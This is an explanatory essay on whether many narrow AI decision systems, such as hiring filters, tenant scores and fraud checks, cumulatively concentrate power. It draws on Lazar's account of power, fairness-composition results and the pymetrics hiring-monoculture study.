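# How many narrow AI systems together affect the concentration of economic and political power

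## What is the claim, and what do "narrow", "cumulative" and "power" mean in it?

A narrow AI system makes one limited kind of decision, such as ranking web pages, screening job applications, flagging payments that look fraudulent or sorting patients by urgency. Employers, landlords, banks, hospitals, public agencies and online platforms use such systems. Computer scientists, lawyers and philosophers have begun to ask what effects the systems have in combination, and in particular whether they concentrate economic and political power.

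An invented case shows why the question is hard. Ruth, a bookkeeper, moves to a new city. An employer's résumé filter screens out her application for one of the thirty jobs she has applied for. A letting agent asks her for a larger deposit because an old rent dispute gave her a low tenant score. Her bank's fraud check holds a transfer for two days. When she goes to hospital with chest pain, a triage tool puts her in the second most urgent group, though a nurse can move her up. Ruth also does accounts for small firms in the evenings, and a search engine lists her website on its second page of results. Each of the five organisations could truthfully say that its system did little to her. Yet she may end the year with less money and fewer clients than someone whose five results went the other way, and she would struggle to say who was responsible.

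People who worry about cases like Ruth's often make two claims at once:

- (a) The systems together shape access to goods such as jobs, housing and care. They also shape credibility (whom an institution believes) and visibility (whom other people can find).
- (b) In doing so, they move power to particular actors, such as the companies that supply the systems, the institutions that use them, or a government that can direct both.

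Ruth's year illustrates (a) but not (b), because nobody in the story ends the year with more control over other people than they had before.

People nonetheless often treat evidence for (a) as evidence for (b), and even careful research can merge the two. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The 272 experts considered 24 risks, including "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". Those who rated this risk gave it, on average, an 18.0% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continue, and 23.5% of the whole panel put it among their top three concerns. An expert who fears wider income gaps and one who fears a handful of dominant firms could have given it the same score for different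 reasons. The item's description also emphasizes those who own or have access to powerful AI systems, so the figures are weak evidence about tenant scores and fraud checks.

### The systems and the organisations behind them

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines narrow AI as a model or system designed for one specific task or a few very similar ones, such as ranking web search results. This definition depends on what a system was designed to do, but for questions about power, how it is used matters more. For example, an employer can use a large language model, which is a program trained on large amounts of text to perform many kinds of language tasks, only to grade résumés. For an applicant, it is then the same as any other résumé filter.

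The philosopher Seth Lazar similarly notes in *Automatic Authorities* (2024) that many of the same political issues arise whether a system uses a deep neural network, a simple statistical regression or old-fashioned symbolic rules. Language models make one difference, because a single model can underlie many narrow systems. This moves us closer to what researchers call algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms.

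Many narrow systems produce a score, a number that condenses the data about a case, and a threshold turns that score into a decision. Suppose a bank's fraud model gives every transfer a score between 0 and 1, and the bank holds everything above 0.9. If the bank lowers the threshold to 0.8, it will hold more transfers even though the model has not changed. The threshold is therefore a policy choice. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (2017) gives an example from pre-trial detention, in which a court might detain white defendants who score above 4 but black defendants only if they score above 6. The paper proves that several common definitions of fairness require separate thresholds like these, while a rule that only maximises public safety applies one threshold to everybody. Whoever sets the thresholds is choosing between those definitions of fairness and maximum public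 safety, whether or not they realise it.

That person may work for the vendor, which builds and supplies the system, or for the deployer, which uses it to make decisions. The EU AI Act makes nearly the same distinction. Its *Article 3* calls the vendor a "provider", meaning a body that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer is a body that uses a system under its own authority, other than for personal purposes. A search company that builds and runs its own ranking is both. The provider and deployer of a résumé filter are usually different organizations, and it can be unclear which of them Ruth should complain to.

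### What makes an effect cumulative

"Cumulative" has a settled meaning in environmental regulation, where damage often comes from many small sources. *Smart cities and cumulative effects on fundamental rights* (Christofi, 2023) applies the idea to digital systems, starting from the European Environment Agency's 1999 definition. That definition covers positive or negative impacts "arising from a range of activities throughout an area or region", where each effect "may not be significant if taken in isolation". American regulators adopted a similar definition in 1979. As recorded by the International Association for Impact Assessment (IAIA), it includes "individually minor but collectively significant actions taking place over time", regardless of which agency or person undertakes them.

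So the actions don't need to share an author, purpose or technology. Their combined effect may be beneficial. If each system contributes only a little, the combined effect could still be either large or small.

Scholars of cumulative environmental effects start with the thing affected, such as a lake or a fish population, and then look for everything that affects it. In Ruth's case, an investigator would start with her prospects, whereas an ordinary audit would start with the triage tool. Environmental agencies have a method for this called cumulative effects assessment, and Christofi wants city governments to adopt it.

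Christofi's main example is privacy. A city installs smart cameras to count passers-by at busy junctions, then adds sensors in parks to see how people exercise and noise meters on street lamps that dim the light when a street is loud at night. Each project has a respectable aim and reasonable safeguards, so each could pass a legal test of proportionality. Together, they might restrict privacy more than the same test would allow. Christofi extends the argument to welfare, where one agency scores unemployed people on their chances of finding work and another scores benefit claims for fraud. Together, these tools could put vulnerable groups at a systematic disadvantage that would be harder to excuse on grounds of cost than any one tool.

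This argument uses plausible cases, without measurements, and supports only (a). Christofi cites research that identified 321 smart city initiatives in Amsterdam and found no central municipal strategy behind them. Residents could lose a lot of privacy to these projects without anyone gaining control of the city.

Writers on AI risk use several related terms. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) uses "diffusion effects" for the aggregate effects of widespread deployment and of interactions between systems. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026), which focuses mainly on conversations with chatbots, uses "accumulative" for harms that develop through repeated use and recurring decisions as well as through connections between deployments. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) covers structural failures that can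 exceed the sum of individual harms. A cumulative effect in the environmental sense can be simpler, such as the sum of five small disadvantages.

### Power to, power over, and how to measure it

Lazar distinguishes two meanings of "power". "Power to" is the ability of a person or group to get things done. "Power over" is a relation in which one party can change another's prospects, options, beliefs or desires. AI increases "power to", but unevenly, since people who are already well placed tend to get the tools first. Lazar treats that unevenness as a matter of distributive justice, the theory of how a society should share out benefits and burdens. "Power over" raises different objections, because it places some people above others even when those with the power behave well.

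The distinction fits the two claims fairly well. When Ruth loses a flat or a client, her power to do things shrinks, which falls under claim (a). Claim (b) is true only if somebody's power over others grows.

On Lazar's account, all five of Ruth's systems are used to exercise power over her, if only a little. The triage tool directly affects her prospects, the tenant score narrows her options, and the search ranking influences what potential clients know about her. A system that only carries out its owners' rules is a tool, so the power belongs to the people who put it in place. Lazar allows that a system could hold power itself if it can substantially affect people, could act otherwise, and is under nobody's effective control.

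An actor's power depends on its degree, scope and concentration. Degree is how strongly the actor can affect someone. For example, deciding whether a person lives or dies is a high degree of power, while choosing which advertisement they see is a low one. Scope is how much of a person's life the actor can affect. Concentration is how many people the same actor has power over.

A very low degree of power can still matter if it is exercised over many people, as in Lazar's example of an evenly divided electorate. Suppose ten million people vote and split equally between two candidates. If a platform can win over three in every thousand of one candidate's five million supporters, 15,000 votes change sides and the other candidate wins by 30,000. The platform would have decided the election despite having almost no power over any individual voter.

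A narrow system can matter most by concentrating power. Lazar's example is COMPAS, a Northpointe tool that scores defendants on their risk of reoffending. Northpointe's chief executive could influence bail decisions across many American jurisdictions by choosing one definition of fairness over another. Before such tools, anyone seeking that influence had to go through legislatures and courts.

Scope, in Lazar's sense, belongs to a particular actor's power over Ruth. The five systems together reach her work, home, money, health and business, but a separate actor deploys each one and reaches only one of these areas, so the scope of each deployer's power over her is small. To get from (a) to (b), someone has to show that the systems are connected, for example because the same vendor is behind several of them or because one organisation can see or steer the others.

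### Can a structure have power?

Some theorists would object that this asks for too much. They would say that Ruth is already subject to power, and that it is a mistake to look for a person who holds it.

They have in mind social structures, roughly the networks of roles, incentives, norms and shared assumptions that make some outcomes more likely for some kinds of people. Lazar grants that the word "power" may fit structures too, and does not claim to settle the decades-long dispute. He reserves the word for agents because other concepts can describe what structures do to people's opportunities, but no other concept describes the relation in which one agent can affect another. Structures still matter on this account, because they often determine who has power over whom.

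The political theorist Clarissa Hayward and the sociologist Steven Lukes debated this point in *Nobody to Shoot* (2012), a written dialogue. Their test case is housing in older American cities. During the twentieth century, industry and middle-class white households left for the suburbs and the Sunbelt, each for its own reasons. Without anyone coordinating the result, the cities' tax base shrank just as Black Americans were arriving from the rural South and needed homes.

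Lukes holds that calling someone powerful partly means holding them responsible. On this view, the uncoordinated part of this history needs a structural explanation, and the word "power" does not apply to it. Lukes's concept of power still covers unintended effects and failures to act, so officials who could have remedied the shortage and did not are powerful to that extent, even if they never saw a problem. Lukes also worries that talk of structural power gives such people an excuse, since they can blame the system.

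Hayward replies that the constraints on poor and Black residents had social causes and could be remedied. Governments had steered money to the suburbs and let each municipality keep its own taxes and write its own zoning rules. A study of power that leaves out such constraints will miss much of what makes people unfree. *On power and responsibility* (Hayward, 2006) had already proposed a different test, based on whether a power relation lets the people it affects help to shape and reshape it. By that standard, Ruth has a complaint if she has no say in how the filters treat her, whoever owns them.

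The two are closer than their vocabulary suggests, because both accept that people can share political responsibility for an outcome without being at fault. The philosopher Maeve McKeown has a useful term for cases that fall between them. She calls a structural injustice "avoidable" when powerful agents could change it but do not. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) applies this term to AI.

Lazar's and Lukes's usage works better for the question of concentration, though. If every unequal pattern counts as power, then (b) follows from (a) by definition, and no evidence could show that (a) is true and (b) is false. Hayward's point is still a reason to take (a) seriously even where (b) is false.

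Lazar (2024) argues in *Governing the Algorithmic City* that search engines and social networks have both structural and agential power, because they pervade social life as laws and customs do, yet one executive can alter them overnight. The argument covers "algorithmic intermediaries", the systems through which people communicate and deal with one another. It expressly excludes tools that only inform a human decision, such as bail scores and models that flag children at risk of abuse. Ruth's search ranking is an intermediary but her triage tool is not, so conclusions about the ranking do not transfer to the tool.

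### Inequality without control, and control without inequality

Suppose forty landlords in Ruth's city each buy a tenant score from a different vendor, and all forty scores count old rent disputes. Tenants with a dispute on file now face refusals everywhere, and the gap between them and other tenants widens. But no landlord controls more flats than before, and no vendor could undo the pattern by changing its own product. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* (2024) describes this general pattern, in which a chain of causes produces injustice although no point in it is blameworthy. Lazar allows that unorganised "aggregates" can have power, so the forty landlords could be said to hold power as a set. But power of that kind has not passed to fewer people, because an aggregate has no procedure for deciding anything.

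Now suppose one vendor replaces the other thirty-nine with a better score that ignores old disputes. Refusals fall and the gap narrows. Inequality has gone down, but power has become more concentrated, because the vendor's chief executive can reverse both changes at any time by changing a threshold.

In the first city, a tenant who is mistaken for someone with the same name when scored suffers an individual harm, and tenants with old disputes are at a disadvantage as a group. In the second city, both problems may have eased, but one identifiable company has gained power over everyone who rents.

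Something like the second city happened on a larger scale during the COVID-19 pandemic. Health authorities wanted smartphone apps to help trace the contacts of infected people. The apps could work well only through a Bluetooth protocol that Apple and Google controlled, and the two companies chose a decentralised design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual contact tracing. Lazar objects that two companies made this decision for everyone, when it belonged to the public health authorities of democratic states. He sets aside whether the companies struck the right balance.

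An objection of that kind does not amount to a prediction of disaster. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) argues that concentration alone does not establish catastrophe or permanent disempowerment; one would also have to explain how the influence becomes harmful and why the available means of correction fail. The paper also does not assume that wide diffusion is safe, since capabilities held by many actors may be harder to monitor and govern.

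## How can many limited systems add up to a large effect?

Small effects can combine into a large one in at least five ways. They can add up across many people, fall repeatedly on the same people, come from errors that several systems share, feed into one another, or push somebody past a threshold. The numbers in the calculations below are invented unless a source is named.

### Small shifts across many people

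The simplest case is Lazar's example of an evenly divided electorate of ten million. If a search ranking gives each supporter of one candidate a 0.4% chance of switching to the other, about 20,000 people switch, or 0.2% of all voters, and the other candidate wins by about 40,000 votes.

The number of voters who switch is very predictable, even though nobody could tell which ones the ranking had moved. If voters respond independently, the total will be within 300 of the expected 20,000 more than 95% of the time.

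Ten rankings that each moved 2,000 people in one direction would produce the same margin. If five moved people each way, the shifts would cancel out. Uncoordinated rankings could swing an election if they happened to lean the same way by chance. Claim (b), that power moves to particular actors, would also require someone to be able to choose the direction.

### Repeated rejection

One rejection usually matters little to someone who applies for many jobs. Suppose ten employers each reject 40% of applicants. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten reject a given applicant is 0.4^10, or about 0.01%. Among a million people who apply to all ten, about 105 would be rejected by every one.

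Now suppose that 10% of applicants face an 85% rejection rate at every employer, perhaps because all ten filters mark down a gap in employment, while the other 90% face a rate of 35%. The average rejection rate is still 40%, but the share of applicants rejected everywhere is now 0.1 × 0.85^10 + 0.9 × 0.35^10, or about 2%. That is nearly 20,000 people in a million, almost all of them from the disfavoured 10%.

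An auditor who looked at one employer would find a 40% rejection rate in both cases. Comparing two employers would not help much either, because the correlation between their decisions is only about 0.09 (0 means unrelated and 1 means identical). Yet this weak correlation multiplies the number of people shut out by almost 190.

Correlation helps applicants, however, when they have to pass every stage of a process, such as ten rounds of hiring. If all ten rounds use the same test, anyone who passes the first will also pass the other nine.

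| Ten gates, each rejecting 40% on average | Fail all ten | Pass all ten |
|---|---|---|
| Independent decisions | 0.01% | 0.6% |
| 10% of people face an 85% rate, the rest 35% | 2% | 1.2% |
| Identical decisions | 40% | 60% |

Whether correlated filters harm people depends on how many acceptances they need. Someone looking for a job, a flat or a loan usually needs only one. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) had ten language models choose between simulated job applicants. The share of applicants whom the models consistently rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3% after a later stage of training that made the models' decisions more alike.

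### Shared errors

Ten hospitals would all be right to turn down a surgeon who has no licence, so repeated rejection doesn't necessarily involve a mistake. A different problem arises when several evaluators make the same mistakes, because people rely on second opinions to catch errors.

Suppose N judges estimate the same quantity. Their errors are equally large on average, and the correlation between any two judges' errors is ρ (the Greek letter rho). Averaging their estimates is then only as good as averaging those of a smaller number of independent judges, which statisticians call the effective number:

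N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

Ten judges count as ten independent judges if the correlation ρ is 0, and as one if it is 1. As the number of judges N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so a million judges with a correlation of 0.5 count as about two.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to simulated betting markets, in which the market price serves as a group forecast. Ten copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model, bet on which of two answers was true. Their errors had a correlation of 0.70, which made the ten copies equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Going from five copies to forty barely changed that number. The market of ten was right 67.6% of the time, compared with 70.2% for a single copy. Across different models the correlation was about 0.40, which would make ten forecasters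 equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones.

These figures may not carry over to other systems. The model was small and is now old, and the questions came from a test built around common misconceptions. Begin and colleagues accept that this may inflate the correlation. They also found that preference optimisation, a stage of training that steers a model towards answers people prefer, makes errors more alike. In a larger, 70-billion-parameter model, it raised the correlation from 0.47 to 0.75 and accuracy from 67.9% to 78.1%, so the same training can make each judge more accurate while making a panel of them less useful. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which covers more than 350 models, also found strongly correlated errors and warns that employers using such models might systematically screen out the same applicants.

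Suppose Ruth's bank sends every held transfer to a second model for review. If both models are built on the same language model, the review may add little because they may make the same errors. But a shared error does not necessarily give anyone control. Separate vendors may all make it because they trained on the same public data, and then none of them could undo it alone, as with the forty landlords' tenant scores.

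### Outputs that become inputs

Ruth's tenant score and her bank's fraud check were separate, but many real systems pass data to one another. According to *Tenant Background Checks Market* (2022), a report by the CFPB, the US consumer finance regulator, most landlords use tenant screening reports. These contain credit histories, credit scores and court records, and many landlords also rely on a risk score that the screening company calculates. A lender's records therefore help determine a credit score, which can affect a landlord's decision about a tenant.

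Errors can pass along the same chain. The CFPB cites a study of 3.6 million eviction court records in which 22% of state eviction cases were ambiguous or false. A landlord who sees only a score, or a recommendation to accept or refuse, cannot spot these errors. Checking a record by hand can cost seven times as much as an automated search, so most screening companies seem to avoid it unless someone disputes the record or a landlord asks. Even accurate data may be a poor guide to whether someone will pay rent. The Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, a law-firm publication, reports that the CFPB found credit history to be a limited predictor.

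When employers also use credit data, the chain can become a loop. Corbae and Glover (2024), in *Employer Credit Checks*, cite a survey in which 60% of human resources staff interviewed in 2009 said their companies checked applicants' credit. An unemployed person with poor credit takes longer to find work, and without work she cannot repair her credit.

In Corbae and Glover's economic model, the trap created by employer credit checks has a modest effect on average. Banning the checks ends the trap and shortens unemployment by 13 days for less productive workers, but lengthens it by 2 days for highly productive ones. A ban also gives people less reason to repay debts, which raises interest rates. Evidence from American states with bans is mixed. Corbae and Glover cite one study in which households in financial distress found jobs faster after a ban, and another in which Black job-seekers' chances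 of finding work fell significantly. Employers who can no longer check credit may rely on worse information instead.

A loop's total effect depends on how much of each setback it passes on. If each setback causes another half its size, the total is twice the original. If each round passes on 90%, the total is ten times the original. At 100% or more, the effect keeps growing until something outside the loop stops it.

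The best-known model of runaway feedback in this field, from *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017), has one police officer, two districts and an urn of red and black balls. Each colour represents one district, and each ball represents a crime recorded there. Every day, the officer draws a ball at random and patrols the matching district. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn. The district with more recorded crimes therefore gets more visits, which add further to its record.

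If the true crime rate is 10% in the first district and 11% in the second, the model eventually sends the officer to the second district almost every day. If the rates are equal, the long-run split depends on chance and on the records the police started with, so the model never detects that the districts are the same.

Residents' crime reports weaken the loop because they also come from places with no patrol, but they don't remove it. Ensign and colleagues propose a correction. If police visit a district 90% of the time, the department should leave 90% of the crimes officers discover there out of the model's update. In simulations with Oakland data, this brought the split of patrols close to the true split of crime between districts.

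The proof applies to a simplified model. When Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol, a commercial product that police in Los Angeles were then using, its predictions swung widely from run to run instead of settling on one district. Vendors kept most such products secret, and Chouldechova and Roth point out in *The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) that it was unclear whether any product in use learned from arrests. The work shows how a runaway loop could arise, but not that one did. If one did, its effects could reach well beyond policing, since tenant screening reports contain criminal records.

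### Thresholds

Suppose a letting agent refuses anyone with a tenant score below 600, and Ruth starts the year at 612. A held transfer makes one of her bills late, which lowers her score by five points. A lender's credit check and an error in a court record each lower it by another five. After the first two deductions she has 602 points and still qualifies. The third takes her to 597 and she loses the flat, though it would be odd to hold only the third responsible. A tenant who started at 650 would still qualify after all three.

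Elections have a threshold too. A 40,000-vote change in the margin decides a tied race but doesn't change the result if one candidate is already half a million votes ahead. The size of a system's effect therefore depends partly on what else has already affected the outcome.

A small addition can also lift someone over a threshold. *Systemic Fairness* (Ray, Padmanabhan and Bouayad, 2023) simulates lending to people whose chance of repaying rises by 0.05 after each loan they repay and falls by 0.05 after each default. Each lender estimates that chance and approves anyone above its own threshold. Suppose a borrower's chance is 0.58 and the only lender requires 0.6. If the lender estimates her chance correctly, it rejects her and her chance stays at 0.58. If a second lender opens with a threshold of 0.5, she can borrow there, repay, and reach 0.63, which is high enough for the first lender to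 approve her too. How much the first lender's rule harms her therefore depends on whether the second lender exists.

### Fair parts and unfair wholes

Regulators could not avoid these problems just by making sure that every system is fair, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018) proved in *Fairness Under Composition*. Their main standard, individual fairness, requires that people who are similar for the purposes of a task have similar chances of a good outcome. Somebody sets a distance between 0 and 1 for each pair of people, based on what matters for the task, and the difference between their chances must not exceed that distance.

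One of their examples is a website with room for one advertisement. A job advertiser and a seller of household goods compete for the space, and the seller always pays more when both bid. Ann and Ben are equally qualified for the job, so the job advertiser bids for each of them half the time. The seller bids for Ann 80% of the time and for Ben 20%, because Ann is more likely to buy. The job advertisement appears only when the job advertiser bids and the seller does not, so Ann sees it 10% of the time (0.5 × 0.2) and Ben 40% (0.5 × 0.8). Each advertiser is fair by the standard for its own task, but the website does not give equally qualified people the same chance of seeing the job.

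The theorem shows that such combinations exist for almost any two tasks and any rule for choosing between bidders, but not how common they are. Dwork and Ilvento do cite a study by Lambrecht and Tucker of advertisements for careers in science and technology. The advertisements were meant to be gender-neutral but reached people unevenly because some groups' attention was in greater demand. The website could solve the problem by choosing one advertiser at random and letting only that one bid. If it tossed a fair coin, Ann and Ben would each see the job advertisement 25% of the time, although the website would sometimes show no advertisement.

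Conversely, parts that look unfair can make a fair whole. Dwork and Ilvento imagine a school where football trials come before orchestra auditions and nobody can do both. Suppose two students are equally good musicians, but one is also an athlete and has a 50% chance of joining the football team. If the orchestra accepted 60% of such musicians, the athlete would have a 30% chance of joining the orchestra and the other student a 60% chance. The orchestra can correct this by considering the non-athlete only half the time, which gives both a 30% chance. An auditor who watched only the auditions would see one student succeed twice as often as an equally good one and wrongly conclude that the system as a whole was unfair.

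Some combined effects are easier to predict. Chouldechova and Roth describe a hiring pipeline in which an applicant must pass every stage, and some group measures of fairness worsen predictably across the stages. If women who reach each of five stages pass it at 90% of the men's rate, they get through all five at 59% of the men's rate (0.9^5). An employer could calculate this from the pass rates at each stage, but no single stage would show nearly as large a gap.

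### When effects cancel

Differences between systems can offset one another. In the earlier example, a tenth of applicants faced an 85% rejection rate at each of ten employers, and about 20% of that group were rejected by all ten. If five of the employers ignored employment gaps and rejected 35% of the group, the share rejected by all ten would fall to about 0.2%. The group would still receive more rejections than other applicants, but almost everyone in it would get at least one offer.

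More attempts can also close a gap after first widening it. Dwork and Ilvento compare two students whose chances of admission at any one college are 50% and 10%, a gap of 40 percentage points. With two applications each, their chances of at least one place are 75% and 19%, a gap of 56 points. The gap first falls below 40 points at the ninth application, because by then the stronger student is almost certain of a place while the weaker one's chances are still rising. This works only if both students can afford the same number of applications and every college gives the weaker one a real chance. A student whom every college automatically rejects gains nothing by applying to more.

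Effects that cancel out in a total may still fall on particular people. If one bank wrongly holds Ruth's transfer and another wrongly lets a fraudulent one through, the total number of transfers held is correct, but Ruth still waits two days for her money.

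## Do hiring filters from the same supplier reject the same people?

The calculations above showed that even a weak correlation between employers' decisions can greatly increase the number of people shut out. To find out whether real hiring filters are correlated, a researcher has to follow the same applicants across employers. An employer's records cover only its own vacancies, but a vendor that supplies many employers may hold the results for all of them.

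Researchers first tested the idea without following real job applicants across employers. In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Rishi Bommasani, Kathleen Creel and colleagues asked whether systems built from shared components, such as the same training data, tend to fail the same individuals, and found that they can. In *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023), Connor Toups and colleagues looked for the pattern in systems already in use.

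Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) were the first to test this, in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*. They obtained data from pymetrics, a supplier of hiring filters, on about 3.4 million people who made 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. They found that pymetrics' filters rejected the same people more often than chance would predict. It is harder to tell how much of this came from the shared supplier.

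### From a set of games to a rejection

Anyone who applied to a pymetrics client played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed, trust and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role being filled from random people in its database. The model scored every applicant between 0 and 1, and those above 0.5 got a "recommend" while the rest got a "do not recommend". On average, 41.8% of applications got a "do not recommend".

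Sometimes two employers used the same model, so anyone who applied to both got the same score from each. Bommasani and colleagues found 42 models that served more than one company, but very few people applied to two companies that shared a model. Usually the models were different but relied on the same evidence, because every position used 12 of the same games and pymetrics reused a person's results for 330 days. If an applicant had played badly one afternoon, every pymetrics client she applied to over the next eleven months would have judged her on those results.

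### How many rejections would chance produce?

Even employers who decide independently will sometimes all reject the same applicant. If Ruth applies for three jobs whose filters independently reject 30%, 40% and 50% of applicants, the chance that all three reject her is 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 6%. If three different people each applied for a different one of these jobs, the chance that all of them would fail is also 6%.

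Bommasani and colleagues used this reasoning to build what they call the baseline of independence. If position j recommends a share s_j of its applicants, the chance that all k positions reject someone is:

P(no recommendations) = (1 − s_1)(1 − s_2) … (1 − s_k)

They averaged this over everyone who had made the same number of applications, and compared it with the share of those people who actually received no recommendations. The actual share was higher than the baseline for every number of applications. Among people who applied for four positions, 10% got no recommendations, and among those who applied for ten, 4% got none. As a rough guide, if every position had independently rejected half its applicants, a higher rate than the actual average, the figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%.

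The 4% figure represents only about 21 people, because about 84% of the applicants applied only once and just 522 applied for exactly ten positions. The figure for four applications is more reliable because it represents about 3,600 people out of 35,712. People in both groups may still have found work, since the data do not cover applications to employers that used other vendors or none.

Bommasani and colleagues also treat "do not recommend" as a rejection, although the employer made the final decision. They argue that this is reasonable because each position attracted 2,404 applications on average, far too many for people to read. But they cite research on smaller applicant pools in which recruiters shortlisted 18–31% of applicants an algorithm had ranked in the bottom half. If pymetrics clients had each independently shortlisted a quarter of the people their filter turned down, about 6%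 of those with ten "do not recommend" results would have missed every shortlist (0.75^10). If they had shortlisted 2%, about 82% would have. The study has no data on how often clients shortlisted people their filter turned down.

### Would any careful screening do the same?

The baseline treats applicants as interchangeable, but some are weaker than others, so two good interviewers who have never met will turn down many of the same people. A rate above the baseline therefore shows that the filters' rejections overlap, but not that a shared supplier caused the overlap.

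To address this, Bommasani and colleagues used a résumé experiment by Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Between October 2019 and April 2021, the experimenters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American companies and recorded which applications led to a callback. Some of the companies probably used algorithms, but they are unlikely to have all used the same vendor.

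Bommasani and colleagues treated two of these applications as coming from the same person if they matched on name, race, gender, age group and several other details. The share of people rejected every time was then close to what independent decisions would produce. Of the fictitious people with two applications, 58.2% received no callback, compared with a predicted 57.7%. Of those with twenty, 0.5% received none, compared with a predicted 0.4%. The researchers conclude that the extra rejections in the pymetrics data may be distinctive of centralised algorithmic assessment.

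However, the comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed the résumés to be equally appealing, to isolate the effects of traits such as race and age. Employers therefore had little reason to agree on which applicants were weak, and their decisions would have looked almost independent even if they all had the same preferences. A fairer test would send the same real applicants through filters from one vendor, filters from several vendors, and human recruiters.

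Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that they had no outside measure of the applicants' ability or of how well the models picked good employees. The 21 people may have been poor candidates for all ten jobs, or good candidates who were bad at the games.

### Would it help to apply more widely?

A pymetrics model always gives the same score to the same game results, so it can assess people for jobs they never applied for. Bommasani and colleagues asked pymetrics to run 495 of its models on 1,000 randomly chosen applicants, and got results for 939. Each of the 939 received a recommendation from at least 52 models, or about 11%. So no applicant in this group failed every model, and someone who failed everywhere she applied could have passed somewhere else.

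She might not have wanted those other jobs, or been able to move to them. For a more realistic test, the researchers listed the models that might have screened each person. If anyone had been screened by both model A and model B, they assumed that everyone screened by A could also have been screened by B. This raised the average number of models per person from 1.23 to 145. The researchers then drew models at random from each person's list and counted how many people received no recommendations.

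That share fell below 0.1% only after 25 applications, when it would have taken 10 if the decisions were independent. This is better evidence of correlation than the 4% figure because it comes from a random sample of applicants. People who apply for ten jobs are unusual, if only because most people stop applying once they find work. The exact number of applications is uncertain, since 0.1% of 939 is about one person. It also understates how hard it is to get a job, because a recommendation only gets an application in front of a recruiter.

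These findings are evidence for claim (a), that the systems together shape access to goods such as jobs. The role of pymetrics bears on claim (b). This one company chose the games, the training method and usually the recommended cut-off for 156 employers, so a change in its policy could have affected applicants to all of them. In Lazar's terms, this is concentrated power, but its scope was narrow. The average applicant made 1.24 applications through pymetrics in four years, and each client chose which employees its model was trained on and what to do with the results. The study does not examine whether pymetrics gained anything from its position.

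### Racial gaps that disappear in the total

The same data also show a disadvantage to groups. American regulators look for "adverse impact", which means a group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's rate and the gap is too large to put down to chance. Researchers from pymetrics had earlier applied this test to all applications combined and found no gap large enough to prompt scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues got the same result for the combined applications, but found gaps large enough to prompt scrutiny when they examined positions separately.

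| Group | Recommended, all positions combined | Positions with adverse impact on the group | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 10.6% | 25.9% |
| Asian | 53.3% | 5.3% | 14.7% |
| Hispanic or Latino | 56.8% | 0.8% | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

Combining results across positions can hide a gap at one of them. Suppose ten positions each attract 100 Black and 100 white applicants. A hiring filter recommends 30 of the Black applicants and 60 of the white applicants for the first position, and 58 and 60 for each of the other nine. The ratio for the first position is 0.5, far below the four-fifths line, but the combined figures are 552 and 600, a ratio of 0.92. The higher recommendation rates for the other nine positions don't help a Black applicant who wants the first job.

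In the real data, the positions with adverse impact were also popular. If Black and Asian applicants for these positions had passed at the same rate as the most successful group, about 11,500 more applications from Black candidates and 29,300 more from Asian candidates would have passed. The gaps arose even though the games included no questions about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

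These percentages are corrected for the false alarms that come from testing hundreds of positions. Without the correction, the figure for Black applicants would be 17.6% of positions. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers left out any position where fewer than 30 people reported it. They therefore expect that they missed some cases. Adverse impact can justify an investigation, but does not by itself make a filter illegal.

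The pymetrics study covers one vendor, which uses an unusual kind of test. Bommasani and colleagues had no access to data from other vendors, and résumé filters may behave differently.

### Language models that read résumés

Employers increasingly use large language models to review applications. Even if their vendors build on different models, those models may make similar decisions.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* used multiple-choice questions to test whether models make the same mistakes. On one set, where each question had three wrong answers, pairs of models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Employers who each buy the best model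 they can find may therefore get models that make similar mistakes.

The researchers also had 20 language models rate 60 real résumés against 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. All the firms in a market advertised the same job, and each interviewed the quarter of applicants that its model ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked people at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75^20). If all 20 used an identical ranking, 75% would get none. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

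Some of that 20% were presumably unsuited to the job. Exclusion also depended on the mix of models. It was only a little higher when every firm chose a model from the same company, but much higher when they all used the same model. For language models, sharing a supplier seems to matter much less than sharing a model. These results don't show whether more people end up jobless, because firms that compete for the same candidates still have to fill their other vacancies.

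Bone and colleagues examined where the agreement comes from. For each of ten models, they compared the base version, which has only learned to predict text, with the finished version, which has also been through post-training. Post-training teaches a model to follow instructions and give better answers. As mentioned above, it also raised the share of consistently rejected applicants from 5.6% to 17.3%.

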